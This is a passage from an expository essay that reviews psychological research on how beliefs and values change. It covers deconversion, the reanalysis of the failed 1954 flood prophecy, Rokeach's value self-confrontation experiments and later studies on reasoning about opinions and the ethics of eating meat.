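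Others were open about protecting their faith. Twenty of the 139 respondents gave religion priority over philosophy. One said that if philosophy led him to contradict the plain meaning of the Bible, he would recheck his reasoning. If he rechecks only when a conclusion surprises him, he may miss mistakes in the conclusions he expected. Only nine respondents gave philosophy priority over religion.

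### What people keep when they stop believing

Suppose a nurse looks after dying patients because she thinks God wants her to, and then stops believing in God. If obeying God was her only reason, she should lose interest in the work. If she carries on as before, she probably also cared about the patients for their own sake, or came to over the years. Losing her belief might remove one of her motives, or it might change only what she says about them.

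The German psychologist of religion Heinz Streib and his colleagues interviewed about a hundred people in Germany and the United States who had left a religion. They treated deconversion as including intellectual doubt, moral criticism of the group, emotional suffering, the loss of religious experiences and leaving the community. Some of those they studied gave up religion altogether, while others joined another group or kept a private faith. On questionnaires, those who had left scored higher on openness to new experience than those who had stayed. Their openness may be one reason they left, but leaving may also have made them more open.

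Moral criticism is often a sign that a person's values have stayed the same. A Catholic who leaves the Church because her bishop hid the abuse of children may be judging him by what she learned in Sunday school. Silone similarly said he left the Communist Party in order to remain a socialist. But someone who leaves a church only because they find the services dull may never have cared much about what it taught.

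Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues use the term "religious residue" for the habits and attitudes that people keep after leaving a religion. *Religious residue* reports their studies comparing religious, formerly religious and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The John Templeton Foundation's summary, *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*, places former believers in a "psychological middle ground" between the other two groups. Their moral attitudes and willingness to help others were closer to those of believers.

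Another possible explanation for that middle position is that those who leave were never as devout as those who stay. A woman whose commitment was 6 out of 10 as a churchgoer and is still 6 today would fall between a believer at 9 and a lifelong atheist at 2 without having changed. To rule this out, researchers have to follow the same people from before they leave.

Van Tongeren's team followed people over time and found that those who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Emma Young, who reported the research for the British Psychological Society, observes that many people who aren't religious volunteer too. Volunteering may be part of how people see themselves, and so may last whatever they believe about God. In that case it wouldn't be a residue of religion, but it would still show that people can lose their faith and go on wanting to help.

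Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *To Hell With the Devil*, studied negative religious beliefs that linger after people leave their religion. A man may have concluded that there is no hell and still lie awake worrying about it. The old fear can also affect what he does, for instance by making him reluctant to tell his mother that he has stopped praying.

Even people who were never devout may have attitudes of this kind. Bownds (2025), in *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal*, quotes research by Gervais and colleagues in which atheists in largely secular countries intuitively preferred religious belief to atheism. They may have picked up this preference from societies that were religious until recently.

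### The flood that didn't come

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December. She said beings from other planets had told her this by guiding her hand as she wrote, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before the flood. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job at Michigan State University's health centre shortly before the predicted date because he kept promoting the prophecy.

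The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. They described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). On the night of the rescue, the followers removed the metal from their clothes and waited, but no saucer came. Early the next morning, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers to spread the news.

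*When Prophecy Fails* presents this as evidence for Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict and try to reduce it. A man who has given up his job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was false. If he can persuade other people that it was true, he will find it easier to believe it himself.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed files. He argues that the group had been looking for recruits all along. Charles Laughead had written to dozens of editors, and at least one magazine had printed his warning. Before the flood was due, Martin had said that her job was now to gather new followers. The researchers wrote in their notes that Laughead told some visiting teenage boys that only 144,000 people would be saved, and they described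 the conversation as a vigorous attempt to sell the boys the idea.

The files also show that the researchers helped to cause the best-known example of believers rescuing their faith. The group treated Riecken, a psychologist, as a holy figure called Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and couldn't afford to doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin, who had been in despair, cheered up at once and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

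Kelly also argues that the belief soon died. The group broke up, and within months Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically. She later became a spiritual teacher under another name, and none of the two dozen volumes of her teachings defends the prophecy or the message about the cancelled flood.

Kelly's case about the researchers' conduct is strong because it rests on their own notes. His claim that Martin abandoned her belief is less certain. Her remark to the magazine could be an attempt to save the prophecy by reinterpreting it. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted, which sounds more like an excuse for the prophecy than an admission that it was false. But if Martin and Laughead had still been convinced, they would probably have tried to convince the magazine's readers, who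 already believed in flying saucers.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. In May 1955 the Laugheads were waiting for another saucer on the word of a different psychic. Kelly replies in his article that a general belief in aliens doesn't count, because Festinger and his colleagues had claimed that faith in this particular prophecy survived. He is right about what they claimed, but the wider commitment matters more for the question of motives. The Laugheads seem to have wanted contact with wise beings from space, and when one route to it failed they looked for another, much as some of Hollander's travellers moved their hopes from one communist country to the next.

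### Groups that survived a failed prophecy

Studies of other groups have rarely found more recruiting after a failed prophecy. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied American Pentecostals who went into shelters to await a nuclear disaster. The Pentecostals came out after six weeks with their faith apparently intact, but made no special effort to convert anyone. A Baha'i group lost both members and conviction when the catastrophe it had predicted did not happen. Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predictions failed.

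Scholars of religion have nevertheless tended to think that groups usually survive failed prophecies. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that many do, although he noted critics' suspicions that the observers had influenced Martin's group. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly argues that this impression comes from survivorship bias. A group that collapses within a week leaves little to study compared with the members, buildings and archives of one that lasts for a century. He finds that even in the published cases, the group most often ended. One group that Dawson counted as a survivor was already defunct, according to Dawson's own source.

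Kelly also finds that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible do better than those that rely on one person's revelations. This makes sense, because believers who calculated a date from the Bible can blame a failed prophecy on their arithmetic, while an innocent mistake is much harder to find when a prophet claims that God told her the date directly.

The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, many of them gave up or went back to their old churches. A minority decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and some of these helped to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. That minority's faith survived a clear disproof, but today's members never had to face the disappointment themselves.

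## Experiments in which people examine their own values

When a prophecy fails, believers think about their faith, but they also lose friends, jobs and dignity. In an experiment, researchers can ask people to examine their values without these losses, and compare them with a group that did something else. The best-known method comes from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who in the late 1960s gave students at Michigan State University an unflattering interpretation of their values.

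### Rokeach's self-confrontation method

Rokeach's survey lists 18 aims in life, including wisdom, a comfortable life, freedom and equality. Each has its own gummed label, and people stick the labels down in order of importance. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes how Rokeach used the survey in his most thorough experiment. Everything took place in one session:

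1. Each student ranked the 18 values for himself or herself.
2. The students guessed how Michigan State students would rank the values on average.
3. The experimenter showed them the real ranking from 298 students. Freedom came first and equality eleventh. He suggested that students in general care much more about their own freedom than about other people's.
4. The students compared their own rankings with this one.
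5. They said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they were involved in it.
6. The experimenter showed them how supporters and opponents had ranked the two values, as in the table below. He suggested that opponents care a great deal about their own freedom but are indifferent to other people's, while supporters want freedom for everyone.
7. The students compared their own rankings with the table, answered questions about the session, and said whether they were satisfied with where they had put each value.

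| Position on civil rights | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, and had taken part in a demonstration | 6 | 5 |
| Sympathetic, but had not taken part | 1 | 11 |
| Not sympathetic | 2 | 17 |

Rokeach thought this worked by making people dissatisfied with themselves. Suppose a student thinks of himself as fair-minded but sees that he has ranked equality fourteenth, much as opponents of civil rights do. He can conclude that he is less fair than he thought, or decide that equality ought to matter more to him. Rokeach expected most students to do the second, because people hold on to their self-image more firmly than to any one value.

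A control group only ranked the values. Both groups ranked them again on three later occasions, and the confronted students moved equality up by more:

| Time since the session | Average rise in equality, confronted students | Average rise, control group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.9 places | 0.7 places |
| 3 to 5 months | 2.3 places | 0.7 places |
| 15 to 17 months | 2.7 places | 0.3 places |

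Three weeks after the session, the confronted students were no more favourable to civil rights than before, but by the later tests they had become more favourable. One would expect this delay if the session changed a value and the students then gradually brought their opinions into line with it.

The students also received letters inviting them to join the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation. Rokeach tracked such behaviour for up to 21 months, and the confronted students joined significantly more often than the control group. This is his most impressive result, because adults' values usually change little over the years and a student who joined the NAACP months later was probably not trying to please a psychologist.

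### Taking the method apart

The session combines several things that might change a person, so McLellan left them out one at a time to see which mattered. His 300 students ranked their values, came back three weeks later for one of five sessions, and ranked their values again four weeks after that. The table shows how much higher each group ranked the two values the second time than a control group did, adjusted for the students' first rankings.

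| What the session left out | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 places higher | 0.9 higher |
| The student's own ranking | 0.8 higher | 1.4 higher |
| Other students' rankings | 0.3 higher | 0.2 lower |
| The experimenter's interpretation | 0.3 higher | 0.2 higher |

The last two sessions had no reliable effect. In one, students looked at their own rankings and heard the experimenter's interpretation, but learned nothing about other students. In the other, students saw all the figures but had to work out for themselves what they meant. The method still worked for freedom when students did not rank their own values during the session, but the effect of that session on equality was too small to be sure of.

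These results cast doubt on the idea that people will correct their values once they examine them honestly. The part of the session most like private self-examination was not needed to change students' values. McLellan's explanation is that people already know roughly what they value, but need to see other people's rankings to be convinced that the survey measures it. In this account, they then need someone to spell out the uncomfortable conclusion, because they will avoid it if they can.

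He had some evidence that students avoided an unflattering interpretation. The 62 students who received no interpretation had to write their own, and he counted it as correct if, like the experimenter's, it contrasted freedom for oneself with freedom for others. Of the students who ranked both freedom and equality high, 12 of 17 gave this interpretation, compared with only 1 of the 16 who ranked both low. Four of the 15 who ranked freedom high and equality low gave it, though it would have implied that they were selfish.

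This looks like the motivated reasoning that Kunda describes, but McLellan assumed in scoring that the experimenter was right. One student wrote that white people don't care about equality because they already have it. McLellan counted this as incorrect, though it is a sensible explanation of the figures. Someone who ranks equality low may also sincerely disagree that this makes her selfish.

Another of his findings fits Rokeach's theory poorly. If the two unsuccessful sessions failed because they left students content with themselves, fewer students should have been dissatisfied after them than after the full session. But 24 and 33 percent were dissatisfied with where they had ranked equality, compared with 34 percent after the full session. Dissatisfied students did move equality further, up or down, than satisfied ones. After the full session, the average moves were 4.3 and 1.6 places.

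Even after the full session, about two in five of the students who had initially ranked equality tenth or lower left its rank unchanged or lowered it.

McLellan also gave the students the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's test, which scores the reasons people give about moral dilemmas, from deference to authority up to principles they have chosen for themselves. Students at the highest level did not respond to the sessions reliably differently from the others, but their values were more stable over the seven weeks and more alike. The average correlation between two students' rankings of the 18 aims was .20 at the lowest level, .27 at the middle and .39 at the highest.

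Smith once hoped for this pattern, in which better reasoning leads people to want more similar things. But only 33 students reached the highest level, and nobody had tracked them as they advanced to it. The reasons that people with egalitarian values tend to give may also score highly on Kohlberg's test. If so, the students would resemble one another partly because they were selected for those values.

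### Reflection or social pressure

Rokeach's students raised freedom as well as equality, by about one and a half places after three weeks. This is odd, because the experimenter had criticised people for caring so much about their own freedom and had given no reason to value it more. The list of average rankings the students were shown probably explains the change. Freedom came first on the list because it had the best average, but in a later sample from the same university the average student ranked it only about fifth. Most students would therefore have seen freedom placed higher on the list than they placed it themselves, and may have moved it up to match what their fellow students seemed to think.

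Conformity of this sort can't explain why equality rose, since it was only eleventh on the same list. But the students may have wanted to resemble the activists, or not to resemble the opponents of civil rights. The psychologist Daryl Bem suggested that social pressures on campus caused Rokeach's early results. Rokeach replied that the control group lived on the same campus and did not change in the same way. This is good evidence that campus opinion wasn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show that the method would have worked on a campus where most people opposed civil rights.

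The two unsuccessful sessions rule out a cruder form of pressure, the wish to look good to the experimenter. Students who heard the interpretation without any figures about other students knew how the experimenter thought they should rank equality, but they didn't put it at the top when they returned.

In 1972 a graduate student at Michigan State tested whether the method worked on other topics. He compared happiness with equality instead of freedom with equality, and told one group that people who oppose labour unions seem to care about their own happiness but not other people's. He showed them real figures, in which supporters of unions ranked equality seventh and opponents ranked it thirteenth. Six weeks later, this group did not differ from a control group on anything he measured. A second group heard the same argument about happiness, applied to civil rights instead of unions, and raised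 equality by 2.3 places in their rankings.

He concluded that the method had worked because its subject was civil rights, not because showing people that their values conflict works in general. He suspected that people were more troubled by being called selfish when the subject was civil rights. A defender of Rokeach could answer that few of these students considered themselves supporters of the unions, so they had no such self-image to live up to. The experiment was also small, with 37 students in the union group and 27 in the control group. But if the method works only on subjects about which people already feel guilty, it relies more on that guilt than on a general examination of values.

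In *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy*, Weddell (1971) tried to use the method to make black students at Southern University in Louisiana more militant. His experimenters told them that students committed to helping the black community ranked "a world at peace" near the bottom of their list and "black value system" near the top. The students' rankings shifted at once, but the change was gone three weeks later. McLellan suggests that these students had never thought of themselves as opposed to peace. Rokeach had asked students to care about equality as well as freedom, whereas Weddell's students had to give up one thing they valued for another.

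*The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change* (Grube, 1976) reports a more direct test of whether a person's self-image limits what the method can do. All the students in it had ranked equality thirteenth or lower. Grube expected this low ranking to conflict with some students' self-image and to fit that of the others. Five weeks after the confrontation, only the students for whom he expected a conflict ranked equality higher than before.

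The second group may have objected more strongly to equality and been harder to influence by any method, but the result still fits Williams's account of deliberation well. A student who wants to be fair-minded has a motive to reason from when she learns that she ranked equality near the bottom, while a student who doesn't mind being thought unfair does not. The first student changes her ranking because of another aim she already had, or in Hume's terms, because the experimenter has set one of her passions against another.

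### Values people have never had to defend

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) asked people to give their own reasons for their values, whereas Rokeach's students had heard someone else's argument about theirs. Maio and Olson define a truism as a belief that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. If values are truisms, people will hold them firmly but have little idea why.

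People who analysed their reasons for particular values changed how important they rated those values, as the researchers had predicted. For example, a woman who has always rated honesty very highly might, when asked why, be able to think only that lying is wrong and that liars get caught. If neither reason seems to justify her rating, she may lower it. Another woman might remember a friend who was badly hurt by a lie, and raise her rating.

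In a second experiment, Maio and Olson gave some people supporting material for their values before asking for reasons, and those people's values did not change. This makes it unlikely that the effort of writing about a value is enough to change it. The values that did change seem to have done so because people looked for support and did not find enough.

If so, a value may change most the first time someone examines it seriously, and less after that. Häggström similarly suggested that people are willing to revise their goals because they are confused about what they want. The experiments don't settle whether the new ratings were better than the old. In a third experiment, analysing reasons made people's ratings of their values worse at predicting their related attitudes, but only among those who readily adjust their behaviour to suit the people around them. Their new ratings, at least, may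 have reflected whichever reasons came to mind that day.

Maio and Olson later studied with Mark Bernard whether people can learn to defend a value. They took the idea from William McGuire, who had shown in the 1960s that people are easily talked out of truisms, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal, unless they have first practised answering objections. Bernard, Maio and Olson found much the same with equality. People who had already worked through arguments about it resisted an attack on it better. A person who has reflected on a value may therefore be harder to talk out of it than one who never has, whether or not the value is worth holding.

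### Defending an opinion one never held

People can also argue themselves into a new opinion without noticing. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people in Lund, Sweden, to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had opposed state control now seemed to have supported it.

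Half the participants only had to read out where their mark was, while the others also had to explain why they held that view. Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 48 percent of the false ones. They accepted the rest as their own, and those who had to explain their answers gave reasons for an opinion they had not expressed.

A few minutes later, everyone rated the proposals again on paper. On the questions where people had accepted a false answer, 73 percent of the new ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the original. A week later, 41 percent still were. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figure was about 12 percent. Defending a false answer seemed to make the change larger. The researchers estimated that people who had only acknowledged a false answer moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale, and people who had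 also defended it moved about 29.

These figures exaggerate the effect on people in general, because those who accepted a false answer had been less confident of their opinion. The tablet switched answers at random, so it is fairer to compare all the switched answers, including the ones people corrected, with all the answers left alone. On that comparison, opinions moved by about 13 points within minutes and by about 5 after a week.

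The evidence about arguing has a similar weakness. Across all the switched answers, people who had to give reasons moved only about 3 points further than those who didn't, which could be chance. The difference appears only among the switched answers that people accepted. Having to explain an answer may have helped people with firm opinions notice the switch, so those who still accepted it may have been less committed. But Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people, so it was probably not due to chance.

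In the second experiment, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test corrected more of the false answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not. So analytic thinking gave some protection against adopting a stranger's opinion, even if it does not make people fairer to their opponents.

In Strandberg and colleagues' experiment in Lund, giving reasons strengthened people's commitment to an opinion, whereas in Maio and Olson's earlier experiments it weakened their commitment to a value. This apparent conflict may be due to how easy the reasons were to find. Most people can think of arguments for and against state control of schools, but it is much harder to explain why equality matters to someone who doesn't already care about it. In both cases, people seem to have judged how strongly they held a view partly by how well they had just defended it.

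The Swedish proposals are also mostly about means. Someone who wants every child to have a good education could switch from supporting local control of schools to supporting state control without wanting anything new. The experiment gives no reason to think that people could be brought to defend cruelty in the same way, which would be more disturbing.

### Two minutes with a moral argument

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether people respond to the quality of a moral argument. Participants read Haidt's story of a brother and sister who sleep together, which is supposed to provoke a condemnation that no argument can shift. Some then read a strong defence of the couple, that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because siblings' children often have serious defects, so disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who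 used contraception. Others read a weak defence, that the couple had brought more love into the world.

Participants who answered straight away found the strong argument no more persuasive than the weak one. Among those who had to wait two minutes, people who had read the strong argument judged the couple less harshly than people who had read the weak one. The researchers varied both the argument and the delay, so this is good evidence that a little time to think helped people tell a better argument from a worse one. The result counts against the strongest reading of Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer's work.

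In another experiment in the same paper, people who solved the bat-and-ball puzzle and others like it before reading moral dilemmas were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Later preregistered replications with more participants have not supported this result, which is unsurprising because similar attempts to weaken religious belief also failed. The replications don't count directly against the experiment on incest, because it gave people an argument to think about and not just a puzzle.

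The change in that experiment was also easy to make, because hardly anyone has to live differently after deciding that two imaginary siblings did nothing wrong. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study had had years to reflect on dilemmas like the trolley problem, but their answers still depended on which case they had read first.

### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

Accepting a moral argument about meat can require people to change what they eat, and Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer used dining-card receipts to check whether students did. In their first study, meat's share of larger purchases fell by 7 percentage points among students who had debated Rachels's argument against eating meat, but not in the comparison group.

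Their second study involved 730 students in three large philosophy classes. All of them read Rachels and discussed his work for fifty minutes, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Before the class, 37 percent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. A few days later, 54 percent did, whether or not they had seen the film. When the researchers invited them to pledge anonymously to avoid such meat for 24 hours, 39 percent did.

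The researchers obtained receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who had not taken part. Among the students who had studied meat ethics, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 percent, while it stayed about the same in the comparison group. The drop was about as large as in the first study. But this time students were not randomly assigned to the comparison group, and those who signed up for a philosophy course may have been more open to the argument. The second study therefore supports the first but is a weaker test.

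The film may have reduced meat purchases further, but the difference was too uncertain to tell. If it did, it changed what students bought without changing what they thought was right, which would fit the weak link between opinions and purchases in the first study. Disgust at the footage could put a student off burgers for weeks without giving her any new reason to avoid them.

It is also unclear why a fifty-minute discussion changed what students ate when years of studying ethics seem to make so little difference to what professors eat. The students may have been hearing the argument for the first time. If so, those it could influence would have changed soon afterward, and further study would add little. Or the effect on students may fade after the period the receipts cover. Following some of the students until they were thirty would help distinguish these explanations.

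### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main experiments. "Not measured" means that the researchers didn't track conduct, and people may or may not have behaved differently.

| What people examined | What changed, and in which direction | How long it lasted | Whether behaviour followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their ranking of freedom and equality, with civil rights as the test | Both values rose | At least 15 to 17 months | Yes, more joined the NAACP |
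| The same, without other students' rankings or without an interpretation | Nothing reliable | No change four weeks later | Not measured |
| Their ranking of happiness and equality, with labour unions as the test | Nothing reliable | No change six weeks later | Not measured |
| Their ranking of peace and a black value system | Towards militancy | Gone within three weeks | Not measured |
| Their own reasons for a value | The value's importance, with no improvement predicted | No lasting change reported | Not measured |
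| A political opinion falsely presented as theirs | Towards the false opinion | At least a week, but weaker | Not measured |
| An argument defending consensual incest | Towards acceptance, if the argument was strong and they had time | Tested only at the time | Not measured |
| An argument against eating factory-farmed meat | Towards condemning it | At least several weeks for purchases | Yes, they bought less meat |

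In both cases where behaviour changed, someone else had supplied the argument and shown what it implied. The students who joined the NAACP had heard an experimenter interpret their values. Those who bought less meat had read Rachels and discussed him with classmates, and in the first study a vegetarian teaching assistant led the discussion. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason better about other people's arguments than about their own. It also means that whoever chose the argument largely determined the direction of the change.

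Both arguments also appealed to something many of the students probably cared about already, such as being fair or not causing needless pain. Grube's result suggests that the effect of the argument for equality depended on this. Nobody has run the equivalent test for meat, but it would be simple. Researchers could ask students months beforehand how much animal suffering troubles them, then check whether those who said it didn't trouble them also bought fewer burgers after the class.
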